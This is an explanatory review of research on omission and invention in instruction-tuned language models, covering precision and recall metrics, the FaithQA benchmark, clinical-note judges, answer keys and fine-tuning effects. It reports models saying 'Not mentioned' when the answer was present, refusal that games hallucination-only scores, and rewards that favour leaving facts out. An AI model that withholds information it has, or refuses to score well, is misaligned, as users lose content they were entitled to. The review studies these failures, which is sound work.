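# Training methods that reduce omission and invention in instruction-following language models

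## What are omission and invention, and how do they differ?

A large language model writes text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. An instruction-following model is trained further to answer a request rather than merely continue it plausibly. An *omission* occurs when the model leaves out something that the request or its source document required. An *invention*, which many papers call fabrication, occurs when the model adds something that neither the request nor the source contains and that the facts do not support. For example, a doctor who asks for a note of a consultation may get one that leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, or one that includes an allergy nobody mentioned.

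Clinical notes are one of the few places where someone has counted both omissions and inventions. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from machine-written notes, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports rates of 1.47% for hallucination (here, statements with no basis in the original data) and 3.45% for omission. About 44% of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Omission was hardly the smaller problem, though the two percentages may not be directly comparable, because inventions are naturally measured as a share of what a note contains and omissions as a share of what it should have contained.

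Omission and invention should be considered together because the easiest way for a model to invent less is to say less. A model that gives shorter answers or declines more questions makes fewer false statements but leaves more out. A report that a training method reduces invention is therefore incomplete without the method's effect on omission, which much of the research does not measure.

### How developers train a model to follow instructions

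Models are first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. A pre-trained model can continue a passage fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because documents sometimes do the same. Developers then train it further using some mixture of three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or another model write example responses to many requests, and training makes similar responses more probable. In preference tuning, someone marks the better of two responses to the same request, and training shifts the model towards that response and away from the other. The most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the marked pairs, while an older approach first trains a separate model to predict the marks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program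 or another model gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and training makes the kinds of response that score highly more frequent.

None of these methods has a built-in definition of omission or invention. If the example responses skip requirements, the model can learn to skip them too. If the people comparing responses like confident detail and do not check it, training encourages confident detail. If a reward only subtracts points for false claims, a response that makes no claims gets the highest possible score.

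### Errors about the request and errors in the content

Both errors can occur at two levels, the request and the content of the answer. A request consists of constraints, which are single checkable requirements such as a topic, quantity, format or exclusion.

| | Omission | Invention |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model ignores a constraint | The model acts on a constraint or an input that the user never gave |
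| Content | The answer lacks a fact that the request or source required | The answer contains a claim that nothing supports |

Invented constraints are the least familiar of the four. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) gives a clear example from a task in which models turn plain-English requests about running software into machine-readable requirements. The user wanted to place a service somewhere and keep processor use below 40%, and Qwen3.5-9B added a requirement that the service run at the edge of the network. The user had not asked for this, but a fact-checker would find no false fact in it. Invented content is easier to picture. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found that when programmers asked for something impossible, every model it tested most often responded with confident fabrication, including version numbers and quotations from manuals.

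A model that misinterprets or ignores part of a request usually gets the content wrong too. If it ignores "from Spain", for example, it will list people who are not from Spain. But an answer can satisfy every constraint and still get a date wrong.

The literature's use of the word *hallucination* obscures the distinction between omission and invention. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant fluent output detached from the source sentence. It now covers failures of *factuality* (the answer conflicts with the world) and failures of *faithfulness* (the answer conflicts with the instructions or the source), and Brunello notes that the field still lacks a quantitative definition. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) counts an answer as a faithfulness hallucination if it disregards the user's instructions,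 even when all its facts are right. By that definition an omitted constraint is a hallucination, so a falling "hallucination rate" could mean fewer inventions, fewer omissions, or both.

Some papers use finer schemes. The judge prompt in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) instructs a language model to grade chatbot responses twice from 1 to 10, once for hallucination and once for omission. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, sort hallucinations into 11 types, with separate entries for missing a stated requirement, leaving out details of the source, adding information the source lacks, and making up an entity. These entries cover three of the four cells above, but an invented constraint has no type of its own. Under their definitions, leaving out source details is an error only if the task calls for a complete rendering, and adding information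 is an error only if the task calls for sticking to the source. A summary, for example, may leave out details that a paraphrase must keep, so a reader has to know what the task required to identify an omission.

Counting the errors separately shows that one remedy can affect them very differently. *Intent Engine* (2026) describes a system for the same kind of software request. Compared with simply prompting a model, the system cut the rate of unsupported constraints from 0.30 to 0.008, a fall of 97%. Missing or incorrect values, within constraints that the model had otherwise got right, fell by only 61%, from 0.20 to 0.08. (Neither count, as defined, covers a constraint that the model dropped altogether.)

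*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that omission and invention have different causes, at least in models that take images as well as text. In one example, a model denied that a photograph contained a spoon, although its internal attention was on the right spot. The researchers attribute this to low confidence in evidence the model had already picked up. In another, the model reported a sink in a picture of a toilet, which they attribute to training data in which sinks and toilets often appear together. They also tested an existing correction method on one 7-billion-parameter model and found that it reduced omissions but increased inventions. This result is weaker support for separate causes than it looks, because the test consisted of yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, and anything that nudges a model towards "yes" will reduce omissions and increase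 inventions, whatever their causes. It does show, on a small scale, that reducing one error can increase the other.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall show the trade-off between invention and omission. Checkers split a response into *claims*, short statements that they can verify one by one. *Precision* is the share of those claims that are supported, so it falls when the model invents. *Recall* is the share of the required items that the response contains, so it falls when the model omits.

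Suppose a request needs 10 facts. Response A makes 5 claims, all correct and required. Response B makes 12 claims, 9 of them correct and required and 3 unsupported.

| | Claims | Correct and required | Unsupported | Required but missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Response B | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

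A has higher precision, and B has higher recall. If a training method made a model that writes like B write like A, inventions would fall from 3 to 0, but the user would lose 4 of the 9 facts they needed. A paper that measured only precision would report this change as a complete success.

Which response is better depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing one, which the ratios don't measure. A common compromise is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two ratios, which gives A 0.67 and B 0.82. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to rank research agents (models that search the web over many steps) on 900 tasks, many of which have a list as their answer. It also sorts each answer into one of four classes: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extraneous items. The last class covers hedging, such as naming both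 Brazil and Italy as winners of the 1994 World Cup. But A and B would both count as partially correct, a class that includes any answer with some but not all of the required items, whether or not it also has wrong ones. Such coarse labels can hide the difference between omission and invention.

Precision also has more than one definition. Gupta and colleagues divide the number of correct items by the number submitted, so a true item that nobody asked for lowers the score. Fact-checking measures depend only on whether claims have support, so the same item doesn't lower them.

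A model can avoid invention entirely by refusing to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model that declines every question scores 100% on a measure that only counts hallucinations. It also reports that ChatGPT-5-mini, when prompted not to make things up, fell back on "Not mentioned" for complex documents that did contain the answer. In *TaxoBench* (2026), where research agents try to find the papers that experts cited, three newer agents did the opposite. They reached at most 25% recall, and they raised it mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

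Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to list what a complete answer would contain. Many papers instead count supported claims up to a fixed number, whether or not the prompt asked for them.

### Intent hallucination

A model can also get the request itself wrong, which Hao, Yu and You (2025) call *intent hallucination* in *Beyond Facts*. Ideally, a response depends only on the constraints in the request. They propose that models often respond as though one of those constraints were missing or had been replaced by another. Such a response is an intent hallucination whether or not it is true.

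They distinguish two forms. Omission means neglecting part of the query. What they call misinterpretation means responding to something the query does not contain, which in the terms used above is invention at the level of the request. Their standard example of omission is a query for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and came from neither England nor Portugal. GPT-4o offered Ferdinand Magellan, noting in the same line that he was originally from Portugal. Hao and colleagues treat such an answer as factually accurate and wrong only about the request. (The example is not quite as clean as that, since Magellan died in the Philippines before the voyage was over.)

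Hao and colleagues' benchmark, FaithQA, contains 20,068 queries. GPT-4 generated them, and human experts checked them after an automatic screening. About a quarter of the queries test omission. Of these, 3,000 ask for a list of things that meet several conditions, on culture, history and technology, and 2,000 ask for stories or poems under rules such as a fixed number of words per line. A task counts as easy if it has up to four constraints and hard if it has more.

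The other 15,068 queries test whether a model notices a missing input. In one task, the model must judge how well a response answers a query given an article, but one of the three is missing. In another, it must compare or summarise three articles but receives only two. The model should point out the gap, then either ask for the missing text or decline.

To grade the answers they devised the *Constraint Score*. A language model first breaks the query into constraints and sorts them by importance. Mandatory ones (place, time, subject, action) have a weight of 3, important ones (qualifiers and quantities) a weight of 2, and optional ones a weight of 1. A language model then decides, yes or no, whether the response satisfies each constraint. The score is the weight of the satisfied constraints divided by the total weight, times 10:

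Constraint Score = 10 × (weight of satisfied constraints) / (weight of all constraints)

The explorer query might break down into four mandatory constraints (explorers, European, sailed round the world, before the 18th century), one quantity (three) and one exclusion (not from England or Portugal), for a total weight of 4 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. An answer that fails only on the time limit scores 10 × 12/15 = 8.0, which counts as partial satisfaction. But Hao and colleagues treat exclusions as optional constraints, so an answer that fails only on the exclusion, the error they use to introduce the concept, still scores 10 × 14/15 = 9.3. Any score of 9 or above counts as strong adherence.

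The formula also has no term for additions. It is in effect a weighted recall over the request's constraints, so an invented constraint lowers the score only if it causes the response to break a real one. The rate of perfect responses, those that score the full 10, is therefore more informative than the average.

On 1,000 responses that people had also graded, the Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50, against 4.72 for a language model asked to give one overall mark, which is itself a flawed way to grade. All 1,000 responses came from the omission tasks, so the comparison does not measure how well the score works when an input is missing.

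### What the tests found

Hao and colleagues ran seven models on samples of 150 questions for each category and difficulty level. These are the percentages of perfect responses for four of the models:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact questions with several conditions | 49 | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| Stories | 38 | 29 | 34 | 8 |
| Poems | 40 | 51 | 60 | 7 |
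| Judging a response, one input missing | 9 | 7 | 29 | 23 |
| Relating articles, one missing | 12 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Summarising articles, one missing | 6 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

GPT-4o met every constraint on about half of the fact questions, but handled a missing input correctly only 6 to 12% of the time. Its average Constraint Score barely reflects this failure, because a response that makes up the missing third article still satisfies most of the other constraints. The average was 7.6 for summaries with an article missing and 8.0 for stories.

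The model failed on missing inputs in several ways. Sometimes it wrote a summary of an article that did not exist and continued with the task. Sometimes it labelled the invented article as hypothetical but used it anyway. Sometimes it was asked to judge a response against a query and, without saying so, judged how well the response summarised the article instead.

The ranking of models on these tasks is not very reliable, because the reported results conflict. In the main results for the task with a query, a response and an article as inputs, GPT-4o gave perfect responses 9% of the time and Mistral 7B 23%. An appendix breaks down perfect responses by which of the three inputs was missing, and its figures average about 25% for GPT-4o and 2% for Mistral 7B. Despite this discrepancy, every model failed most of the time.

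When Hao and colleagues checked the failed fact answers against Wikipedia, they found that between 30% and 64% of GPT-4o's were accurate, depending on topic and difficulty. A fact-checker would have passed all of these, which is the best evidence in the paper that measuring invention alone misses a real class of error. GPT-4o-mini's failed answers were true more often than GPT-4o's on every topic and at both levels of difficulty, so a fact-checker would miss a larger share of the smaller model's errors. By Hao and colleagues' own definition, this contradicts their conclusion that fact-checking becomes less effective as models grow.

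They also report that the perfect rate consistently falls as constraints multiply. This holds for stories, where GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 22%, but the results for fact questions are mixed. GPT-4o's rate fell from 70% to 43% on history but rose from 42% to 53% on technology, and Llama 3 70B did better on the hard questions in two of the three topics. The hard questions also concern less well-known subjects, so even where the rate falls, the number of constraints may not be the reason.

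All seven models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). No later FaithQA scores appear to be public, so the percentages above describe an older generation of models. The paper does not test any training methods for reducing omission or invention.

A newer, related test by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) compared more recent models and ranked GPT-5 first for controlling hallucinations. However, its faithfulness category combines omitted requirements with over-extensions, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two improved.

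Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure omission and invention separately in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, which applies the idea of intent hallucination to research agents. They used 100 queries chosen for being prone to hallucination. The five agents whose planning they could observe neglected between 4% and 28% of the restrictions in the queries, while only 0.4% to 4% of the agents' actions departed from what the user wanted. Zhan and colleagues conclude that incomplete coverage is the larger part of the problem. That is probably right, but the two ranges are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of restrictions and the second a share of actions, and an agent takes many actions for each restriction.

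Two real systems in their results behaved somewhat like responses A and B. OpenAI's agent neglected the fewest restrictions (4%) and fabricated about 15% of its claims. Salesforce's agent neglected the most restrictions (28%) and fabricated about 11% of its claims.

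## Why are omissions harder to detect than inventions?

A checker can look up an invention because it appears in the text, but can find an omission only by knowing, or working out, what should have been there. The restrictions that Zhan and colleagues' research agents neglected were stated in the queries, so anyone could check for them one by one. Most omissions are harder to find because nobody has written down what the answer should contain.

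*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical reason why omissions are harder to detect. A reviewer who can always tell whether a given item belongs on a list can go through the list and remove every wrong entry. To find a missing entry, though, the reviewer must first think of it. Without knowing how many entries there should be, or checking every possible candidate, the reviewer can't be sure that the list is complete. The argument applies to people as well as machines. Reviewers often notice omissions, but they can't prove that an answer is complete just by checking what it contains.

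### How automatic fact-checking works

Many automatic measures of invention build on *FActScore* (2023). A language model first breaks a response into claims that each contain one piece of information. A verifier (a program or another model) then checks each claim against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia and labels it as supported or unsupported. The response's score is its precision, the fraction of its claims that are supported.

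*FActScore* averages a model's scores over the prompts it answers and excludes those it declines. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the method's assumptions: there is no dispute about whether the source supports a statement, the source does not contradict or repeat itself, and every statement matters equally. A wrong drug dose therefore lowers the score no more than a wrong birthday does. *FActScore* leaves measuring recall to future work.

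The method suits biographies, where nearly every sentence is a factual statement, better than it suits answers that mix facts with advice and opinion. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted it to the mixed kind. Their system works like this:

1. A language model goes through the response one sentence at a time. It sees up to three earlier sentences and one later one, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It writes out only the verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with enough detail to check, and skips advice, fiction and opinion.
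2. A program enters each claim into Google and keeps up to ten results.
3. A language model reads the results and marks the claim as supported only if they support every part of it.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score.

When people checked 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one label, "unsupported". An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted, and it may well be true. This makes precision only a rough measure of invention, but it at least starts from claims that are in the text.

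### Why counting claims does not measure completeness

Song and colleagues also wanted to penalise answers that were too short. They had no list of what each answer should contain, so they borrowed a substitute from an earlier system called SAFE, which counts supported claims up to a fixed number K:

Claim-count recall = min(1, S/K)

Here S is the number of supported claims in the response, and K is the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses to the same type of prompt. The final score, F1@K, is the F1 score with claim-count recall in place of true recall.

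The measure is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as its main yardstick and presents it as capturing "sufficient coverage and completeness". (It takes K from the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used all extracted claims, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

But the formula doesn't take the request into account. Suppose that K is 10 and that two answers about a new prescription each contain 10 supported claims. One includes the warning for people allergic to penicillin. The other leaves it out, which is dangerous, and gives the year the drug was approved instead. Both score 1.0. A third answer that contains only the 5 facts the patient asked for scores 0.5, even though it is complete.

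Taking K from the models' own responses adds to the problem. If every model leaves out the same fact, none is penalized, and if they all give shorter responses, K falls. A single K also applies the same standard to a question that needs 3 facts and one that needs 30.

F1@K rewards guessing when a response has fewer than K supported claims. If *S* of a response's *n* claims are supported, the score simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. For example, a response with 6 supported claims out of 8 scores 0.67 when K is 10, so adding a claim with only a 40% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Training on F1@K can therefore push a model to say more, but it doesn't show the model what it left out.

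### Measures that start from what should be there

The list of required content that true recall needs can come from the prompt or from reference texts.

*Beyond Omission* (2026) derives a checklist of "required information units" from each task's prompt and marks a unit as critical if leaving it out would by itself create a material risk or defeat the task. It used these checklists to compare three models in Bengali and English. The number of critical omissions did not differ between the languages, but the two open-weight models scored clearly lower in Bengali on measures of coverage and success. An answer can evidently mention a required point without conveying it adequately, so even a good checklist needs more grades than "present" and "absent".

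Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use reference texts. They object that K is hard to choose and that claim-count recall can't identify which facts are missing. Their own score is

Comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

where the facts come from a set of texts that they assume contains everything important for the question.

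Researchers tried three ways of finding facts missing from a response. The most elaborate splits the response and the reference texts into statements, discards irrelevant ones, and asks a language model, pair by pair, whether one statement implies another. A reference statement counts as covered if something in the response implies it. With 20 statements in the response and 50 in the references, this takes 4,450 comparisons. Another method, which needs less computation, turns the texts into questions and compares the answers found in the response with those found in the references. The simplest gives a model the question, the references and the response, and asks it to list what the response covers and what it misses.

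The simplest method worked surprisingly well, though Dejl and colleagues found it less robust and its results less detailed. All three methods depend heavily on the reference texts, so if the search that gathered those texts missed a fact, the score won't account for it.

### Can models see a gap when they have the original?

Models have struggled to find omissions even when given the full original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and changes to software code, each with a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and asked for the missing pieces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 score of 71%, and no model got above 40% on the code.

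Fu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse with three of the models, inserting lines instead of removing them. The models scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to detect, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or a program, while a text with a missing line still looks normal.

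They attribute the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, because a gap contains no text to attend to. They found that putting a visible marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But the marker also shows where to look, so other explanations could also account for the improvement.

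These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The practical problem is also different, because someone checking a summary or a medical note has no original version of it to compare it with.

### Judges of clinical notes

Medical notes are a good place to study this problem because omissions in them are common and dangerous. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of notes drafted by "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in these audits, which fits the higher rate of omission that Asgari and colleagues found. The exact share depends on how strictly the auditors count, and omissions are harder to confirm than other errors. In a companion audit by Fox's group, the verification panel upheld 25% of suspected fabrications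 but only 6% of suspected omissions.

Many companies check these notes with a *judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and grades the note as a whole. To test such judges, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one.

The eight judge designs differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it answered yes or no or gave a mark out of 10, and whether it graded once or eight times. The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is how often the judge gave the flawed note a lower mark than its complete counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

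A judge at work in a hospital sees one note, without its twin, so it also matters how often it raises false alarms. Some of the yes-or-no judges flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The table compares the best of the eight designs by paired discrimination with two methods that did better:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
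|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one (several steps) | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts, then check each one (a single prompt) | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Rewording the judge's instructions hardly helped. Composo, where Fox's group carried out the study, had been using a judge whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line brought no improvement. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised paired discrimination, but only to 0.56.

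The better methods detect omissions by checking the note for one expected fact at a time. In the multi-step version, a language model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. A model then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. An automatic prompt-rewriting program independently produced a single-prompt version of the same procedure, which worked only when the judging model could reason before answering. The single-prompt version costs about a tenth as much per note, but it returns only a low score, while the multi-step version identifies the missing fact.

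A judge given a list of facts detects omissions better when it checks each fact separately than when it gives one overall mark. On a held-out set of notes, giving the judge a list raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts makes omissions harder to detect, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, a cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

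That rule requires someone to decide which facts are critical. Two models that graded the importance of the same details agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but one of the models and the set of details were also different.

Coverage checks are poor at detecting inventions because an invented fact does not reduce coverage. The coverage score from the longer method reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than all eight ordinary designs, so a system that relies on it would need a second judge for inventions. The single-prompt method avoided this problem and scored 0.98.

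### How far to trust the clinical results

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and designed the multi-step method. The group has released its test pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can check the work.

A more specific worry is that the method resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the test, since both begin by listing facts from the transcript. They answer that a simpler fact-by-fact method with different prompts separated the pairs about equally well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the method every time, but ten notes is a small sample, and the physician was one of the authors.

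The rates in the table also don't carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the multi-step method flagged 22% of the notes in which the companion audit had verified no error, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of those flags may be correct, because the audit was not exhaustive. After Fox and colleagues reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of notes with omissions and flagged 5% of the others. Neither method works well when the removed fact also appears elsewhere in the note, and the multi-step method caught none of the 57 such cases.

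The eight ordinary judges answered without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but it improved more on inventions, so the gap between the two widened. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which always reasons, caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms. Better judges therefore help, and the table's rates for ordinary judges probably understate what current models can do.

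*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* reports that trained classifiers also did worse on omissions in mental health chatbot responses, with F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.64, compared with 0.72 to 0.85 for hallucinations. Omissions were the more common error in both datasets, which ordinarily makes a high F1 easier to achieve. In the public dataset, just over half of the responses had an omission, so flagging every response would have scored 0.68 on the usual definition of F1. An existing detection method called SAC3 was an exception, finding 16% of the omissions and none of the hallucinations.

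People may not have the same weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or factual mistakes. The task was different, so the comparison is loose. But physicians plausibly do relatively well on omissions because their training gives them an idea of what a message should contain before they read it.

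### When a model reviews or writes the answer key

Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry outside medicine. They asked models to repair answer keys for questions of the form "list every word that can mean this". The correct answers came from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed.

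| Reviewer | Added words caught | Removed words restored | Needless additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong entries about 6 to 7 times as often as missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but mostly because it suggested many more words of every kind, including over 5 unnecessary ones for a key that was already correct.

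WordNet lacks some synonyms, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a task with exact answers. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, was given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It caught 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones, a smaller gap than in the first test, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct answer keys and additions to 54% of them. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9-point difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving the reviewers more help, such as the correct number of entries, might have narrowed the difference between the two kinds of error, but neither test did so.

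Repeated review can leave omissions as a growing share of the remaining errors. If each round removes wrong entries but restores no missing ones, precision rises and recall stays the same. Developers who use a model to filter or correct training examples run the same risk.

Chen and colleagues also tested a flawed key as a reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to name a whole number that satisfied a rule, such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5". In some runs the reward came from an exact key, and in others from a key written by Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's key was good, with recall of 0.93 and precision of 0.99. Training raised accuracy from 89% to 97.2% with the exact key and to 95.3% with Qwen's key, a difference of 1.9 points. The exact key did better in all six pairs of runs.

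On the synonym task, where the written keys contained only half of the right answers, the loss was 18.5 points. That figure is less reliable because WordNet is incomplete and one group of models was trained on the same standard later used to grade it. Omissions from the key were probably not the main cause of the loss. Before training, about 11% of the model's correct answers would have received no reward because they were missing from the key, while 26% of rewarded answers were wrong by WordNet's standard. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would eliminate the correct answers missing from the key, but it did not.

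Models can overcome this difficulty when a short rule defines the answers. GPT-5.1 is good at judging whether a single word fits a rule but, without reasoning, was much worse at listing all the words that fit. When Chen and colleagues let it reason first, the F1 score of its lists rose from 0.67 to 0.98, level with its judgements of single words. Small models did at least as well without reasoning if they wrote the rule as a short program and let a computer apply it. Writing software tests, where no short rule defines what to include, was harder. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably and GPT-5.1 not at all. Medical notes and long answers are more like software tests in this respect.

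### What this means for training

Preference tuning relies on a judge to decide which of two responses is better, and paired discrimination measures how well the judge does this. The best of Fox and colleagues' ordinary judges would rank a pair correctly about 94% of the time when the responses differed by an invention, but only about 63% of the time when they differed by an omission. The resulting preference data would teach the model much less about omissions than about inventions.

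In reinforcement learning, each response gets its own score. If the same judge gave that score, removing a fact from a complete note would raise the chance of the note being flagged only from 6.5% to 8.3%. A model that is unsure of a fact risks a penalty by including it and almost none by leaving it out, so training would favour leaving it out. Fox and colleagues did not train a model this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. Adding claim-count recall to the reward would discourage very short answers, but the missing fact would earn no more than any other true statement. To penalise its absence, the reward has to check for that particular fact, which is why some developers now use checklists as rewards.

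## How does ordinary instruction training cause these errors, and does changing its data help?

Most instruction training consists of SFT on good example answers, followed by preference tuning, without checklists. Either step can teach a model to invent, even if every example answer is true. SFT can train the model to state facts that it never learned in pre-training. In preference tuning, judges often prefer long, detailed answers, which give the model more chances to be wrong.

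### Training on unfamiliar facts

Suppose the training data includes the question "Where was Maria Novak born?" with the answer "Brno". If the model had already learned this fact, the example trains it to use what it has learned when asked. If its earlier training never mentioned Novak, it may eventually memorise the answer, but the example also trains it to name a birthplace for someone it has no information about. It may then do the same for other unfamiliar people.

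Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with 10 different sets of worked examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

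The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm. With further training it learned them too, and accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well (accuracy is in per cent, and each share is a fraction of the whole training set):

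Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, this formula predicts a score of about 40.6% for a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. The predicted score falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown ones as well.

One model was trained only on true statements of facts it did not already know. When training stopped early, it scored 95.6% on questions that the original model had always answered correctly. After 50 passes through the training data, it scored 55.8%, so the training had made it get some questions wrong that it used to get right.

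Gekhman and colleagues suggest either stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. However, training only on facts that the model always got right produced a lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts that it got right only some of the time (43.6%). None of these results cover omission, because each question had one short answer and the researchers measured only accuracy.

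Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the overall share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data can be a poor guide to the risk of hallucination. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught a small model about some of them before fine-tuning, so that they could tell exactly which facts were new to it. In one test, every fine-tuning example about one attribute, such as the degree subject, concerned an unfamiliar person. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model had already been taught about, and accuracy on unrelated real-world questions also fell.

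A small number of unknown examples did serious damage when the training data had no known examples of the same attribute, but much less damage when known examples were included. A company that fine-tunes a model on a topic new to the model, such as the company's unreleased products, could therefore face a larger risk than the size of the dataset suggests. Stopping training early may not be enough, since the damage appeared after only three passes through the data.

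Dang and colleagues also found that after training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words, as if any degree could answer a question about a person's degree. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored attention to the name and removed much of the error.

### Rewards that favour long answers

In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues examined both stages of training on Meta's Llama-2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on human-written answers to 3,200 instructions. The fine-tuned model then graded its own responses for how well they followed instructions, and the researchers used DPO to train it towards the higher-graded responses.

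This made the model much better at following instructions, according to a GPT-4 judge, but its answers to general instructions grew 64% longer and its biographies 22% longer. The average biography gained 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones. Lin and colleagues blame the reward, which scores the whole response with one number and gives little weight to accuracy.

On two test sets, longer answers added more correct facts than wrong ones. The average answer gained 6.2 correct facts and 5.6 wrong ones on a set of general factual questions, and 6.9 correct facts and only 1.0 wrong one on a third test set, called FAVA. A reward that favours length therefore seems to increase inventions but probably also reduces omissions, and a method that only shortens answers would undo both effects.

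### FLAME: training on the model's own answers

Lin and colleagues began with a small experiment on biographies. Giving Llama-2 7B access to retrieved documents raised the precision of its biographies from 39% to 55%. But a model trained on these more precise biographies reached a precision of only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on biographies that Llama-2 had written without documents.

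That difference is small, about two extra wrong facts per biography. The difference in preference tuning was much larger. Precision fell to 23.5% when DPO favoured the document-based biographies over the model's own, but reached 41.6% when it favoured the more accurate of the model's own biographies over the less accurate ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that the document-based examples contained facts the model didn't know, and that imitating them taught it to make claims beyond its knowledge.

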